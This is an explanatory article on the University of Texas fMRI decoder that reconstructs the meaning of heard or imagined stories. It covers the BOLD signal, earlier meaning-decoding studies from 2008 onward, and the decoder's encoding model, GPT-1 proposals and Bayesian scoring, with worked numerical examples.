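# The University of Texas decoder that turns brain scans into sentences

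## What the Texas team published and what a brain scan records

A language decoder is a computer system that turns a recording of someone's brain activity into the words the person was hearing, trying to say, or silently going over. Researchers build decoders mainly in the hope of helping people who can no longer speak, for instance after a stroke, and partly because a working decoder is evidence about how the brain handles language. For years, the most successful systems needed electrodes inside the skull. Methods that didn't require surgery typically produced only single words or short phrases.

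On 1 May 2023 *Nature Neuroscience* published "Semantic reconstruction of continuous language from non-invasive brain recordings", which describes a decoder that went further without surgery. Jerry Tang, Amanda LeBel, Shailee Jain and Alexander Huth built it at the University of Texas at Austin. The decoder uses functional MRI (fMRI), which tracks brain activity indirectly, through changes in blood oxygen. Three volunteers each listened to 16 hours of stories in the scanner, and the team trained a separate decoder for each of them, according to *Brain decoder turns a person's brain activity into words* (2023), a summary by the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which helped fund the work.

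Given scans from a new story, the decoder produced continuous text that came close to the original's meaning about half the time and occasionally matched its wording, according to UT Austin's *Brain Activity Decoder Can Reveal Stories in People's Minds* (2023). When one speaker said "I don't have my driver's license yet", the decoder produced "She has not even started to learn to drive yet".

Tang, then a doctoral student in computer science, led the study with Huth, then an assistant professor of neuroscience and computer science. Jain was a graduate student and LeBel a former research assistant in Huth's laboratory. Huth and Tang filed a patent application on the work, so the two people reporters quote most often about the decoder have a commercial interest in it. Van Deelen reported in *Researchers Report Decoding Thoughts from fMRI Data* that the team had posted an earlier version on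 29 September on bioRxiv, where biologists share papers before peer review.

### Blood as a stand-in for neurons

fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity, rather than the electrical signals of neurons. When the neurons in a patch of brain become more active, the small vessels nearby widen and more blood flows in. That blood contains haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen, whose magnetic properties depend on whether oxygen is attached. Haemoglobin without oxygen slightly distorts the scanner's magnetic field, which makes the MRI signal from the surrounding tissue fade faster.

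Busy brain tissue uses more oxygen, but its signal usually gets stronger. *Assessment of brainstem function and haemodynamics by MRI* explains that the supply of blood rises by more than the tissue's demand for oxygen, so the share of haemoglobin without oxygen falls. In classical experiments on the sensory parts of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer), blood flow rose about two to four times as much as oxygen use, a ratio that *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex* gives as the textbook case. Researchers call the measurement the blood-oxygen-level-dependent (BOLD) signal.

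Several steps separate a neuron firing from a number in the data, and any of them can go wrong. Huth described the BOLD signal to Freeman (2023), in *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*, as a "noisy, sluggish proxy for neural activity". The signal and the tissue's oxygen use can even move in opposite directions, according to the paper on oxygen metabolism, so a bright spot on a scan may not be a more active one. This probably matters less for a decoder, because the Texas method learns from hours of data how each point in a particular brain responds to language, and a point where the signal reliably falls is as useful as one where it reliably rises.

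The method needs reliable scans, and reliability varies from person to person. In *A natural language fMRI dataset for voxelwise encoding models*, LeBel, Wagner and colleagues (2023) released recordings from eight healthy people with normal hearing, including the three whose longer recordings were used for the decoder. All eight heard one story five times, in separate sessions, and the researchers measured how closely each person's five responses agreed. Agreement was highest in the three people from the decoding study. The decoder therefore had unusually good scans, and those of a person picked at random would probably be worse.

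### Why one image mixes twenty words or more

An fMRI scan divides the brain into small cubes called voxels and records one signal value for each voxel at each time point. In the Texas recordings, voxels measured 2.6 millimetres on each side, and a brain contained more than 80,000 of them. The scanner took a complete image every two seconds, so a ten-minute story produced a table of about 300 rows, one for each image, with a column for every voxel.

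The two seconds between images are slow for following speech, but the lag in the blood is a bigger problem. *Magnetic Resonance Imaging to Visualize Stroke and Characterize Stroke Recovery* describes how the BOLD signal in a healthy brain dips very slightly for a second or two after a burst of neural activity, peaks about four to five seconds after the burst, and takes roughly ten more seconds to recover. Freeman's article gives a simpler figure of about ten seconds for the whole rise and fall. On either account, a word leaves its strongest trace in an image taken several seconds later, with weaker traces in the images around it.

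The response to one word takes about ten seconds to come and go. In that time the scanner takes five images and the speaker says roughly 20 to 34 words, so each image contains overlapping traces of all of them, some near their peak and others fading. *fMRI2GES* (2025), a paper on reconstructing a speaker's gestures from fMRI, estimates that a native English speaker says around 20 words in ten seconds. The storytellers in the Texas recordings, most of them from the podcast *The Moth*, talked faster. The basic set of 27 stories, counting repeats, has 78,893 words over 11,543 images, or nearly seven words per image and about 34 in ten seconds.

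Suppose a storyteller says "my brother sold the car" in the two seconds between one image and the next. A few seconds later, the scanner records a blend of the responses to "brother", "sold" and "car", on top of what remains from the sentence before. If the storyteller had said "the car my brother sold", the blend would have been much the same. Word order and exact wording are therefore hard to recover from such data, but it is easier to tell that the story concerns a relative, a sale and a car. This example treats the brain's response as a sum of responses to single words, as LeBel and colleagues do in their basic models, which is a simplification because people understand words in context. Huth told Freeman that the team could not recover exact words because "we always see words mashed together", but that it could recover the overall idea.

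Even this is possible because the scanner measures so many places at once. Five images of 80,000 voxels give 400,000 values for those 20 to 34 words. Neighbouring voxels largely duplicate one another and all of them are noisy, so the amount of useful information is far smaller. Still, different parts of the cortex respond to different kinds of meaning, and the pattern across them narrows down what the person could have been hearing. The team has some direct evidence that the spatial detail matters. To estimate how the method would do with a cheaper and coarser technique, the researchers blurred their fMRI data and ran the decoder again. Freeman reports that its performance got worse but did not drop to zero.

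### Encoding models, decoders and language models

It is easier to predict a scan from words than to get words from a scan. A given story, heard by a given person, should produce roughly one response, whereas a given response is compatible with a great many sentences. Researchers therefore often begin with an encoding model, which predicts brain activity from the words a person hears or imagines. The models that LeBel and colleagues released have a simple form. For one voxel, the predicted signal at time *t* (in seconds) is

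ŷ(t) = w₂·x(t−2) + w₄·x(t−4) + w₆·x(t−6) + w₈·x(t−8)

Here x(t) is a list of numbers that describes the words spoken around time *t*, for example by which other words tend to appear near them in ordinary English text. Each w is a list of weights that the model learns for that voxel. There are four lists because the blood responds late, and the delay can differ between voxels. The model uses the words the person heard two, four, six and eight seconds earlier and learns a separate list of weights for each delay, so researchers don't have to assume that every voxel has the same lag. To test the model, they use it to predict the response to a story they left out of the training, then compute the correlation between the prediction and the measured signal.

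A decoder works in the other direction, from brain activity to words. The Texas decoder uses an encoding model to check candidate texts against the scan. A language model, a program that gives the probability of each possible next word from the words before it, helps generate the candidates. Huth told Brisbin (2023), in *‘Science fiction into science fact’*, that the team had used GPT-1, an early ancestor of the models behind ChatGPT.

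### Implants and recordings from outside the skull

A brain-computer interface records brain activity and turns it into commands or messages, so that a person can operate a device or communicate without using muscles. *Brain-to-Language Decoding* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods that record from inside the skull and from outside it. Inside the skull, surgeons can lay electrodes on the surface of the brain or push them into the tissue. Methods that record from outside include fMRI; electroencephalography (EEG), which measures voltages on the scalp; magnetoencephalography (MEG), which measures the magnetic fields that brain activity produces; and functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS), which uses light to track the same blood changes as fMRI, at lower resolution.

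Electrodes in the brain record neural activity directly, which avoids the lag in the blood, but implanting them requires neurosurgery. Huth told Brisbin that speech implants tend to pick up how a person is trying to move the mouth, while the fMRI decoder uses the ideas the person is hearing or thinking about. Attempted mouth movements correspond fairly directly to particular sounds and words.

In September 2026, a team at the University of California, San Francisco published results from three people with paralysis, each with an implant over the part of the cortex that controls movement. The system decoded attempted speech and gestures together, as the Chinese news site 央广网 reported in *单个脑机接口装置同步解码言语与手势* (2026). The study is easy to confuse with the Texas one because both appeared in *Nature Neuroscience* and had three participants, but the teams and methods are different. At the University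 of California, Davis, an implant let a man with the nerve disease ALS speak with 99% accuracy over two years of independent daily use, according to Constantin's *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (2026).

That 99% can't be compared directly with the Texas figure of "about half the time." Yang and colleagues distinguish verbatim transcription, which aims at the exact words, from semantic reconstruction, which aims at the meaning, and warn that the two need different tests even though both produce text. The Texas decoder does semantic reconstruction. It also depends on a scanner that can't leave the laboratory, so it can't be used in daily life, however accurate it is.

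### What counts as a thought

The university's announcement was about stories in people's minds, and Brisbin's interview ran under a headline about a decoder that "can turn your thoughts into readable text". In the experiments, "thoughts" covers stories the volunteers heard, stories they silently imagined telling, and silent films they watched.

Hearing speech is the weakest of the three senses of "thought", and most of the data come from it, including all the training scans and the sentence about the driver's licence. UT Austin presents that sentence as a translation of the participant's thoughts, but the thought was a line the participant had just heard through headphones.

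Imagined stories are closer to what most people mean by thinking, but they are harder to study. When someone listens to a recording, the researcher knows every word and when it occurred, but when someone tells a story silently, the researcher knows only the instructions and, as Yang and colleagues point out, has to take care to separate the cue from the content. The volunteers imagined telling one of five brief stories, and the researchers could identify which one from the decoder's text. Huth told Brisbin that a person has to be "very deliberately, actively" thinking a sentence for the method to work. The study did not test passing thoughts, memories that come up on their own, or opinions a person would rather keep quiet. In November 2025, Huth was still saying that such models cannot pick out private thoughts, and told Scientific American, in *AI Decodes Visual Brain Activity*, that "Nobody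 has shown you can do that, yet".

The volunteers also watched four short silent videos. Although the decoder had trained only on spoken stories, it produced text that described some of the events on the screen. That would be hard to explain if the decoder depended on the sound of words or the movements of speaking. In UT Austin's *Improved Brain Decoder Holds Promise for Communication in People With Aphasia*, Huth interprets the result to mean that "what we're decoding isn't actually language" but something above the level of language, which the brain uses for a story whether a person hears it or watches it.

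## From recognising single words to mapping meaning, 2008 to 2022

Researchers had been recovering meaning from fMRI for about fifteen years before the Texas decoder, but at first they could recover only the meaning of a single object that a person thought about on cue. In *Using fMRI Brain Activation to Identify Cognitive States*, Shinkareva, Mason and colleagues (2008) at Carnegie Mellon University showed twelve people line drawings of five tools and five dwellings. Each drawing appeared for three seconds, followed by seven seconds of rest so the blood had time to respond before the next one. The participants had listed properties of each object beforehand (for a castle, perhaps "cold", "knights" and "stone") and tried to think of the same ones every time.

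The team trained a classifier, a program that sorts scans into a fixed set of labels, to rank the ten objects from most to least likely. Rank accuracy is 1 when the right object is ranked first, 0 when it is ranked last, and 0.5 on average for guessing. The mean was 0.78, which puts the right object about third out of ten. The classifier could have relied mostly on shape rather than meaning, because the visual parts of the brain respond to the shape of a hammer when someone looks at one. But it also did better than chance using some single regions outside the visual cortex, including part of the left parietal lobe, so shape probably wasn't the whole explanation.

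### From sixty nouns to any noun

A classifier of this kind can only choose among objects it has met in training. Mitchell, Shinkareva and colleagues (2008), in *Predicting Human Brain Activity Associated with the Meanings of Nouns*, got round the limit with an early encoding model. They described each noun by 25 numbers, which record how often it appears near each of 25 verbs, such as "eat", "push" and "ride", in a trillion-word collection of text. For a noun *w*, the predicted activity in voxel *v* is

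ŷᵥ(w) = c₁f₁(w) + c₂f₂(w) + … + c₂₅f₂₅(w)

Here f₁(w) is the noun's score for the first verb, and c₁ is a weight that the model learns for that verb in that voxel. "Celery" scores 0.84 for "eat", so its predicted scan contains a large share of the "eat" pattern. The model can predict the scan for any noun in the text collection, even if no one has ever been scanned while thinking about it.

To test this, the team scanned nine people as they viewed 60 nouns, each shown with a picture six times. They trained the model on 58 of the nouns, predicted the scans for the other two, and matched each prediction to the real scan it fit better. Across all possible pairs, the matches were correct 77% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Accuracy fell to 62% when both nouns came from the same category, such as celery and corn. In a harder test, the model ranked 1,001 candidate words by how well they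 matched a single scan. Its mean rank accuracy was 0.72, which is well above chance but places the correct word about 280th on the list.

Just, Cherkassky and colleagues (2010), in *A Neurosemantic Theory of Concrete Noun Representation*, dropped the pictures and showed eleven people only the printed words. Rank accuracy was 0.724, which means the correct word ranked about 17th out of 60 on average. When the researchers trained the classifier on ten people and tested it on the eleventh, it did almost as well, at 0.720, so the patterns for these nouns are fairly similar from one brain to another. Three kinds of meaning accounted for much of the performance: whether a person handles the object, whether it gives shelter, and whether it has to do with eating. A fourth factor was the length of the printed word. Without it, accuracy fell to 0.676, so some of the success came from how the word looked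 on the screen. The team had excluded eight other volunteers, six of them because their responses weren't stable enough.

Bullinaria and Levy (2013) judged in *Limiting Factors for Mapping Corpus-Based Semantic Representations to Brain Activity* that more elaborate versions had improved little on the 2008 model and that accuracy was still rather limited.

### Maps of meaning from films and stories

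Huth, then at the University of California, Berkeley, worked with Jack Gallant on experiments in which people watched or listened to something continuous, rather than seeing items one at a time with rests in between. They relied on statistics to separate the effects of things that came close together.

For the first of these studies, *A Continuous Semantic Space* (2012), Huth, Nishimoto and colleagues scanned five men, three of them co-authors, during two hours of film clips. An observer labelled every second of film with the objects and actions on the screen. The labels came from WordNet, a database that links words by "is a" relations, so a clip showing a wolf also counted as containing a canine and a mammal. This gave 1,705 categories. For each voxel, the team fitted a weight for every category at delays of four, six and eight seconds. They predicted the voxel's response to a scene by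 adding the weights for everything in it.

Each of thousands of voxels had 1,705 weights, too many to interpret directly, so the team used principal components analysis, which finds the few dimensions along which a large table of numbers varies most. Four dimensions were common to most participants. The first separated things that move from things that don't, the second separated people and communication from everything else, and the other two roughly contrasted civilisation with nature and living things with non-living ones. Preferences changed gradually across the cortex, which counts against the idea that each category has its own area. Along one stretch, for example, a region that responded to people gave way to one that responded to animals, and then to one that responded to human action and outdoor spaces.

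Huth and colleagues also used the weights to test what a scan contains. From 18 seconds of brain activity, the full model identified the right stretch of film 76% of the time, against 1.9% by chance. A version that used only the four shared dimensions was right 49% of the time, so much of the information lay in finer distinctions that the shared map missed. Film makes language harder to study, because a voxel that seems to respond to talking may really respond to the sight of a mouth. The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't fully separate the two with only two hours of data.

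Stories played through headphones remove that problem. In *Natural speech reveals the semantic maps that tile human cerebral cortex*, Huth, de Heer and colleagues (2016) had seven people, again including two authors, listen to more than two hours of *The Moth Radio Hour*. The researchers described each word with 985 numbers, each based on how often the word occurs within 15 words of one of 985 common English words. The lists for "month" and "week" are very similar (a correlation of 0.74), unlike those for "month" and "tall" (−0.22).

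The model had the same form, with the same four delays, as the one LeBel and colleagues later released. The team added 41 features for speech sounds and speaking rate, so that a voxel that responds only to fast speech wouldn't be mistaken for one that responds to meaning. That makes 4,104 weights for each voxel, but the training stories supplied only 3,737 images for estimating them. Ordinary regression has no single best answer when the unknowns outnumber the observations. The team therefore used ridge regression, which adds a penalty for large weights, so a weight grows only if it improves the fit by more than it adds to the penalty. When tested on a ten-minute story left out of training, the fitted models predicted responses in areas spread over much of the cortex.

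The team used the weights to draw an atlas of 77 areas in the left hemisphere and 63 in the right that responded to words with particular kinds of meaning, such as social, visual or numerical. The balance between the two sides was unexpected, since studies of people with brain damage tend to place word meaning on the left. Huth and colleagues suggested that stories may engage the right hemisphere more than the single words and short phrases used in most experiments. The layout was similar in all seven people, but they had all grown up in Western industrial societies, so the study couldn't separate the effects of shared anatomy and shared experience.

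Several of the mapped areas belong to a network that scientists associate with introspection, and the team wrote that inner speech "might be decoded using these voxel-wise models". A commentary in Discover was more cautious. Its author thought the method might distinguish a thought about "child" from one about "yellow", but would have much more trouble with "son" and "daughter". The maps probably justified that view in 2016, since they placed words in broad domains, and predicting a scan from a known story is much less than working out an unknown story from a scan.

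### Choosing the right sentence

In *Toward a universal decoder of linguistic meaning from brain activation*, Pereira, Lou and colleagues (2018) decoded meaning directly from brain scans. Their decoder produced a semantic vector, a list of 300 numbers that positions a word or sentence relative to others based on which words appear together in ordinary text. Vectors for related words lie close together, so a decoder that learns how brain activity varies along each of the 300 dimensions should be able to place a word it was not trained on.

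A scanning session has room for a few hundred items at most, and a basic English vocabulary has about 30,000 words, so the researchers had to choose which words to train on. They sorted the vocabulary into 200 clusters of related words, dropped 20 clusters that were hard to interpret, and picked one representative word from each of the rest. Sixteen people then thought about these 180 words, helped by a sentence, a picture or a group of related words. For each person, the team fitted a separate ridge regression for every dimension of the vector, using the 5,000 most informative voxels.

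The researchers then tested the decoders on whole sentences. Some participants returned to read short passages about subjects such as musical instruments or opera, one sentence at a time. Each sentence appeared for four seconds, followed by a four-second gap, and the participants saw every passage three times. The researchers represented each sentence by the average of the vectors for its content words, then checked whether the vectors they decoded from two scans were closer to the right sentences than to the wrong ones.

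| Choice between two sentences | First set (8 people) | Second set (6 people) |
|---|---|---|
| On different topics, such as an accordion and a butterfly | 81% | 85% |
| On the same topic but from different passages, such as an accordion and a clarinet | 70% | 75% |
| From the same passage, such as two sentences about an accordion | 68% | 70% |

Chance accuracy is 50% throughout. The second set is the stronger evidence because the agency that funded the research wrote the sentences and the team handed over the decoder before the test. The decoder's training on single words also carried over to sentences, which is impressive.

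Picking a sentence from a set is still much easier than writing one. In a choice between two, the decoded vector can be far from the correct sentence's vector and still count as right, as long as it is further from the wrong one's. Errors are more visible with more alternatives. When Pereira and colleagues ranked all 384 sentences in the first set, the mean rank accuracy was 0.76, so the correct sentence came about 93rd on average. They also ranked the 30,000-word vocabulary by closeness to each decoded vector. For a typical sentence, the highest-ranked word that appeared in it came around 1,200th.

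A decoder that writes its own sentences has no list to choose from. A vocabulary of 30,000 words allows about 6 × 10⁴⁴ ten-word strings, nearly all of them nonsense. Even an averaged vector that the decoder gets exactly right can't identify a single string, because averaging loses the order of the words, so "the dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" have the same average.

### Sound from electrodes on the brain

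Researchers who recorded from inside the skull could instead try to recover the sound. In *Reconstructing Speech from Human Auditory Cortex*, Pasley, David and colleagues (2012) worked with fifteen patients who were having surgery for epilepsy or a brain tumour and had electrodes on the surface of the temporal lobe, near the ear. The patients listened to words or sentences, and the team used the electrical activity to reconstruct a spectrogram, a chart of how much energy a sound has at each pitch from moment to moment.

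The average correlation between reconstructed and real spectrograms was 0.28, rising to 0.43 in the four patients with the most closely spaced electrodes. In one of those four, the researchers compared each reconstruction with the spectrograms of 47 candidate words. When they averaged several hearings of each word, the median rank accuracy was 0.89, which means the correct word ranked roughly sixth. With a single hearing, it was 0.76. A listener could not clearly make out the words in the reconstructed audio.

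Some of the 47 "words" were invented, and one of these, "thack", ranked first on its list. A model of meaning couldn't have identified it, because "thack" has no meaning. But the method doesn't work when someone watches a silent film, because there is no speech to reconstruct. It also needs finer timing than fMRI can provide. Pasley and colleagues reconstructed the spectrogram in steps of ten milliseconds, and they note that listeners rely mainly on changes in loudness and pitch that occur between one and eight times a second. An fMRI scanner that takes an image every two seconds can't follow anything faster than one cycle every four seconds, and the delay in the blood response blurs the signal further.

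### What language models added

In the Berkeley maps and in Pereira's decoder, a word has the same list of numbers wherever it appears, so "bank" has one list for both the side of a river and the financial institution. To predict the next word, a neural-network language model keeps a set of numbers that it updates as each word arrives, so the numbers after "she rowed to the bank" differ from those after "she owed money to the bank". Researchers can use these numbers as the features in an encoding model, with the same regression and delays as before.

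Jain and Huth, by then at UT Austin, did this in 2018 and got better predictions than single-word features gave in nearly every part of the brain they examined. By feeding the language model distorted context, they found that part of the gain came from context and part from the model's better descriptions of individual words. Other groups reported similar gains over the next few years with larger models such as GPT-2. A decoder needs an encoding model that predicts different scans for different sentences, and single-word features barely distinguish two sentences with the same words in a different order. Good predictions don't show that the brain works the way a language model does, but a decoder can work even if it doesn't.

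Context didn't help in every experiment. Pereira and colleagues repeated their analysis using vectors computed from whole sentences instead of averaged word vectors, and the results were virtually the same. They thought their form of regression might not suit the sentence vectors. Another possible reason is that their participants read short, separate sentences, where earlier words matter less than they do ten minutes into a story.

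### Why fMRI still looked too slow

By 2022 researchers could predict the brain's response to a story and pick a sentence from a list, but the usual view was that fMRI would not yield continuous language because the BOLD signal is slow. Pereira and colleagues called the signal "temporally smeared" and spaced out their stimuli for that reason, and the Carnegie Mellon teams had allowed seven seconds of rest after every noun. Natural speech has no such pauses, so each image covers several words, and the noun studies' method of working back from one scan to one word could not work.

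## How the decoder turns a scan into sentences

The Texas team's decoder guesses what the person might have heard, predicts the scan that each guess would have produced, and keeps the guesses whose predicted scans are closest to the real one. An image that blends twenty words is less of a problem for this method than for one that works back from the scan to words, because the predicted scan for a twenty-word guess is a blend too.

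*How Many Bytes Can You Take Out Of Brain-To-Text Decoding?* (Antonello, Tang and colleagues, 2024), a later paper from the same laboratory, calls this a Bayesian decoder, after the rule of probability behind it. The paper contrasts it with a direct decoder, such as the one Pereira and colleagues built, which uses regression to predict the numbers that describe a text straight from the scan. In *Encoding and decoding semantic representations with Alexander Huth*, an episode of The Language Neuroscience Podcast, Huth said that direct regression is hard to get working, mostly because it ignores how those numbers vary together. If each number comes from its own regression, the full set may not match any sentence a person could say. The Bayesian decoder avoids this problem because it guesses the words first and computes the numbers from them.

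### Sixteen hours of stories for each volunteer

The predictions have to be good for one particular brain, which takes a lot of data. *Reporting Summary* (Huth, 2023), the methods form that accompanies the *Nature Neuroscience* paper, lists 16 training sessions for each volunteer. The first was for an anatomical scan and short tests that locate the areas involved in hearing and movement. In each of the other 15, the volunteer listened to five or six stories from *The Moth Radio Hour* or *Modern Love*, a *New York Times* podcast. The volunteers were all members of the laboratory, and they returned for sessions over several months, which would be demanding for a patient.

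LeBel and colleagues count 82 stories for each of the three volunteers, including one they kept for testing. The stories last 949 minutes, or just under 16 hours. The scanner took one image every two seconds, which comes to about 28,000 images per person. The volunteers' only task was to listen. One person transcribed all the stories by hand, software aligned each transcript with the audio, and the researchers checked the timing of every word.

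Huth says the decoder needs so much data because meaning is varied. English has only about 40 speech sounds, so a fairly short recording contains most of them in many combinations. People talk about far more things than that, and the training stories have to include a reasonable sample of them. According to LeBel and colleagues, decoding performance rose roughly with the logarithm of the amount of training data, so going from 8 hours to 16 brings about the same gain as going from one hour to two. Jalouzot, Thual and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing fMRI Data Acquisition for Decoding Natural Speech with Limited Participants*, trained a direct decoder on the same recordings and found that its accuracy was still rising at 13.5 hours. More scanning would probably have helped the Texas decoder too, but another gain of the same size would have required 16 more hours of scanning per person.

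### Predicting a scan from a text

The encoding model needs each word as a list of numbers. The team got these numbers by running the word and the five words before it through the language model GPT-1 and recording the model's internal state. GPT-1 has 12 layers, each of which processes the output of the layer below. Sato and Kobayashi (2025), who rebuilt the system step by step in *Decoding Semantic Representations in the Brain Under Language Stimuli*, report that the decoder uses the 768 numbers from the ninth layer.

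A storyteller says about six words between one image and the next, so about six lists of numbers have to be combined into one. LeBel and colleagues do this with a smooth filter that weights each word by how close it is in time to the image. A word exactly on the boundary between two images counts half towards each. Simple averaging would create artificial jumps, because two words spoken moments apart on either side of the boundary would count entirely towards different images.

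The blood responds slowly to brain activity, so the encoding model uses the four delays described earlier, from two to eight seconds. Each feature has four weights for a given voxel, one per delay, which together show how the voxel's response to that feature rises and falls.

Here is an invented case. Suppose a voxel responds when a storyteller mentions a place, and its weights for that feature are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 at the four delays. After a single mention, the model predicts exactly those values two, four, six and eight seconds later. If the storyteller mentions another place two seconds after the first, the model adds a second copy of the curve, starting two seconds later:

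| Seconds after the first mention | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One mention | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Two mentions | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The second row has only one peak, so nobody could read two separate words off the scan. But the two rows are clearly different, and a decoder that compares complete predictions with the scan can identify which text fits better.

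With 768 features at four delays, the model has 3,072 weights to learn for each voxel. It finds them by ridge regression, which Huth and colleagues had already used for their 2016 maps. For each voxel, the computer chooses the weights that make this total as small as possible:

Σₜ [y(t) − ŷ(t)]² + α Σⱼ wⱼ²

The first part is the squared difference between the measured signal y and the predicted signal ŷ, summed over all the images. The second part, the penalty, is the sum of the squares of all the weights, multiplied by a number α.

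Unlike the 2016 study, the decoder had more images than weights, about nine per weight, so ordinary regression would have given an answer, though probably a poor one, because many of GPT-1's 768 features rise and fall together. Suppose two features are almost identical in the training stories and the voxel's signal is about twice either of them. Weights of 1 and 1 fit well, but so do weights of 101 and −99, and a little noise in the scan could lead ordinary regression to choose the second pair. In a new story where the first feature was 0.1 higher than the second, the large weights would shift the prediction by about 10 and the small ones by only 0.1. Ridge regression avoids the large pair because it penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which is 20,002 for the large pair and 2 for the small pair.

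A larger α makes the predictions steadier but flatter. Sato and Kobayashi tried ten values between 10 and 1,000 for each voxel. They repeatedly fitted the model to part of the training data, tested it on the rest, and kept the value that predicted best.

The same kind of test determines which voxels the decoder uses. It keeps the 10,000 it can predict best, out of more than 80,000. Huth said on The Language Neuroscience Podcast that most of the cortex responds to meaning to some degree, and the two big exceptions are the areas for vision and those for movement and bodily sensation.

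Even the best voxels are hard to predict. In *The Capacity of Thought*, Suvakovic, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026) reran the method with some changes. Their predictions had an average correlation of 0.34 with the measured signal in one volunteer's top 100 voxels. That leaves about 88% of the variation in the signal unexplained, so a single voxel provides little evidence about which text is right.

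### Working out when the words came

To predict a scan from a candidate text, the decoder also needs the time at which each word occurs. During training, these times come from the transcripts. For a new scan, the decoder estimates them by predicting the number of words directly from the brain activity.

The auditory cortex, which processes sound, is more active when a person hears faster speech. To locate it in each volunteer, the team played a one-minute recording ten times and looked for voxels that responded the same way each time. The recording contained 20 seconds each of the band Arcade Fire, the radio presenter Ira Glass and a babbling brook. A linear regression then uses the activity in those voxels to predict how many words the person heard between one image and the next. It uses the four images after that interval, again because the blood responds late. If the regression predicts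 six words in two seconds, the decoder needs a new word about every third of a second.

In Sato and Kobayashi's version, the predicted and actual counts had a correlation of 0.74. They had averaged the scans from five hearings of the same story, which removes a good deal of noise, so predictions from a single hearing are probably less accurate. In *Decoding Continuous Character-based Language from Non-invasive Brain Recordings*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) built a decoder for Chinese that predicted the number of written characters. Their correlations for three listeners were only 0.39, 0.33 and 0.08. They argue that moderate errors matter little, because a language model can express the same meaning in more words or fewer. That seems reasonable for a decoder that aims at meaning, as long as the errors don't build up until the text runs well ahead of the scan or behind it.

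### Proposals from GPT-1

The decoder has a small vocabulary of 4,668 words, according to Suvakovic and colleagues, but those words can form far too many texts to check. GPT-1 reduces the number by limiting the candidates to words that are likely to come next.

In the decoder, GPT-1 therefore both supplies the numbers that describe each word and suggests the words. These tasks can be split between models, and Suvakovic and colleagues used the newer GPT-2 to suggest words while keeping GPT-1 for the numbers.

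GPT-1 was originally trained on unpublished books. The Texas team trained it further on Reddit comments and on 240 autobiographical stories, totaling more than 400,000 words, from the same two podcasts that the volunteers heard. None of these stories was used in the scanner. The extra training makes GPT-1 much more likely to generate the kind of thing people say when telling stories about their own lives. This suits the recordings in the study, but would probably be less suitable for decoding other kinds of thought, such as thoughts about a tax return.

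Sato and Kobayashi start the text with "He", "I", "It", "She" or "They", as the earlier work did. Each time the timing model indicates a new word, GPT-1 gives a probability for every possible next word. The decoder takes the most likely words until their probabilities add up to 90%, and drops any that are less than a tenth as likely as the top word. If the text so far is "I opened the" and the most likely next word is "door", with a probability of 0.40, any other word needs a probability of at least 0.04 to be considered. "Window" and "letter" might get through, but "volcano" would be excluded regardless of the scan.

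### Scoring a candidate against the scan

The decoder should pick the text that is most probable given the scan. The encoding model supplies the reverse, the probability of a scan given a text, and Bayes' rule connects the two:

P(text | scan) = P(scan | text) × P(text) / P(scan)

The vertical bar means "given". P(scan) is the same for every candidate text, so it makes no difference to the ranking and the decoder can leave it out:

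P(text | scan) ∝ P(scan | text) × P(text)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". P(text), which comes from the language model, is how likely the words are before anyone looks at the scan. P(scan | text) measures how well the text accounts for the scan.

To calculate P(scan | text), the team assumes that the measured signal equals the prediction plus random noise with a Gaussian, or bell-shaped, distribution. Small misses are then common and large ones rare. If the noise in each voxel is independent of the noise in the others, the logarithm of the probability is

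log P(scan | text) = −½ Σᵥ (rᵥ − r̂ᵥ)² / σᵥ² + constant

Here rᵥ is the measured signal in voxel *v*, r̂ᵥ is the signal the encoding model predicts for the candidate text, and σᵥ² is the variance of the noise in that voxel. The score is a weighted squared error, so an error in a reliable voxel, where σᵥ² is small, counts more against a text than an equal error in a noisy one.

An invented example with only two voxels shows how the parts fit together. Before decoding, the team rescales each voxel so that its average is 0 and its standard deviation 1, so a reading of 1.0 is one standard deviation above that voxel's average. Suppose the scan reads 1.0 in the first voxel and 0.2 in the second, and the noise variance is 0.25 in both. There are two candidate texts:

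| | First voxel | Second voxel | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scan | 1.0 | 0.2 | |
| Text A predicts | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 |
| Text B predicts | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8² + 0.6² = 1.00 |

Dividing each total by twice the variance, which is 0.5, gives 0.04 for A and 2.00 for B. The difference is 1.96, so the scan favours A by e^1.96, or about 7 to 1. If the language model assigns B twice the probability of A, multiplying by P(text) halves A's advantage to about 3.5 to 1.

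The result depends heavily on the noise. A variance of 0.25 is optimistic, since Suvakovic and colleagues' correlation of 0.34 implies a variance nearer 0.9 for a rescaled voxel. At 0.9, the scan favours A by only about 1.7 to 1. The language model's higher probability for B now outweighs the scan, making B more likely overall by about 1.2 to 1. When the brain data are poor, the decoder still produces fluent text, but more of it comes from the language model.

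The decoder can use such noisy voxels because it has 10,000 of them. If every voxel favoured the right text by just 1.001 to 1 and the noise in each was independent, the combined odds would be about 22,000 to 1. Real voxels are not independent. A movement of the head or a change in breathing affects thousands of them together, and a decoder that treated each as a separate witness would be far too confident. The full formula therefore uses a covariance matrix C, a table that records how the noise in every voxel varies with the noise in every other:

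log P(scan | text) = −½ (r − r̂)ᵀ C⁻¹ (r − r̂) + constant

This is still a weighted squared error, but the weights now depend on the combination of misses. In the two-voxel example, suppose the variance is again 0.25 and the noise usually pushes both voxels in the same direction, with a correlation of 0.5. Text A's predictions are slightly too low for both voxels, a pattern this noise often produces. Text B's prediction is too low for the first voxel and too high for the second, which happens less often with this noise. The odds in favour of A therefore rise from 7:1 to about 50:1.

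To estimate the matrix, the team predicts the scans for training stories that it left out of the fitting and measures how the errors vary together. For 10,000 voxels, the matrix has about 50 million distinct entries, so the estimate is bound to be rough.

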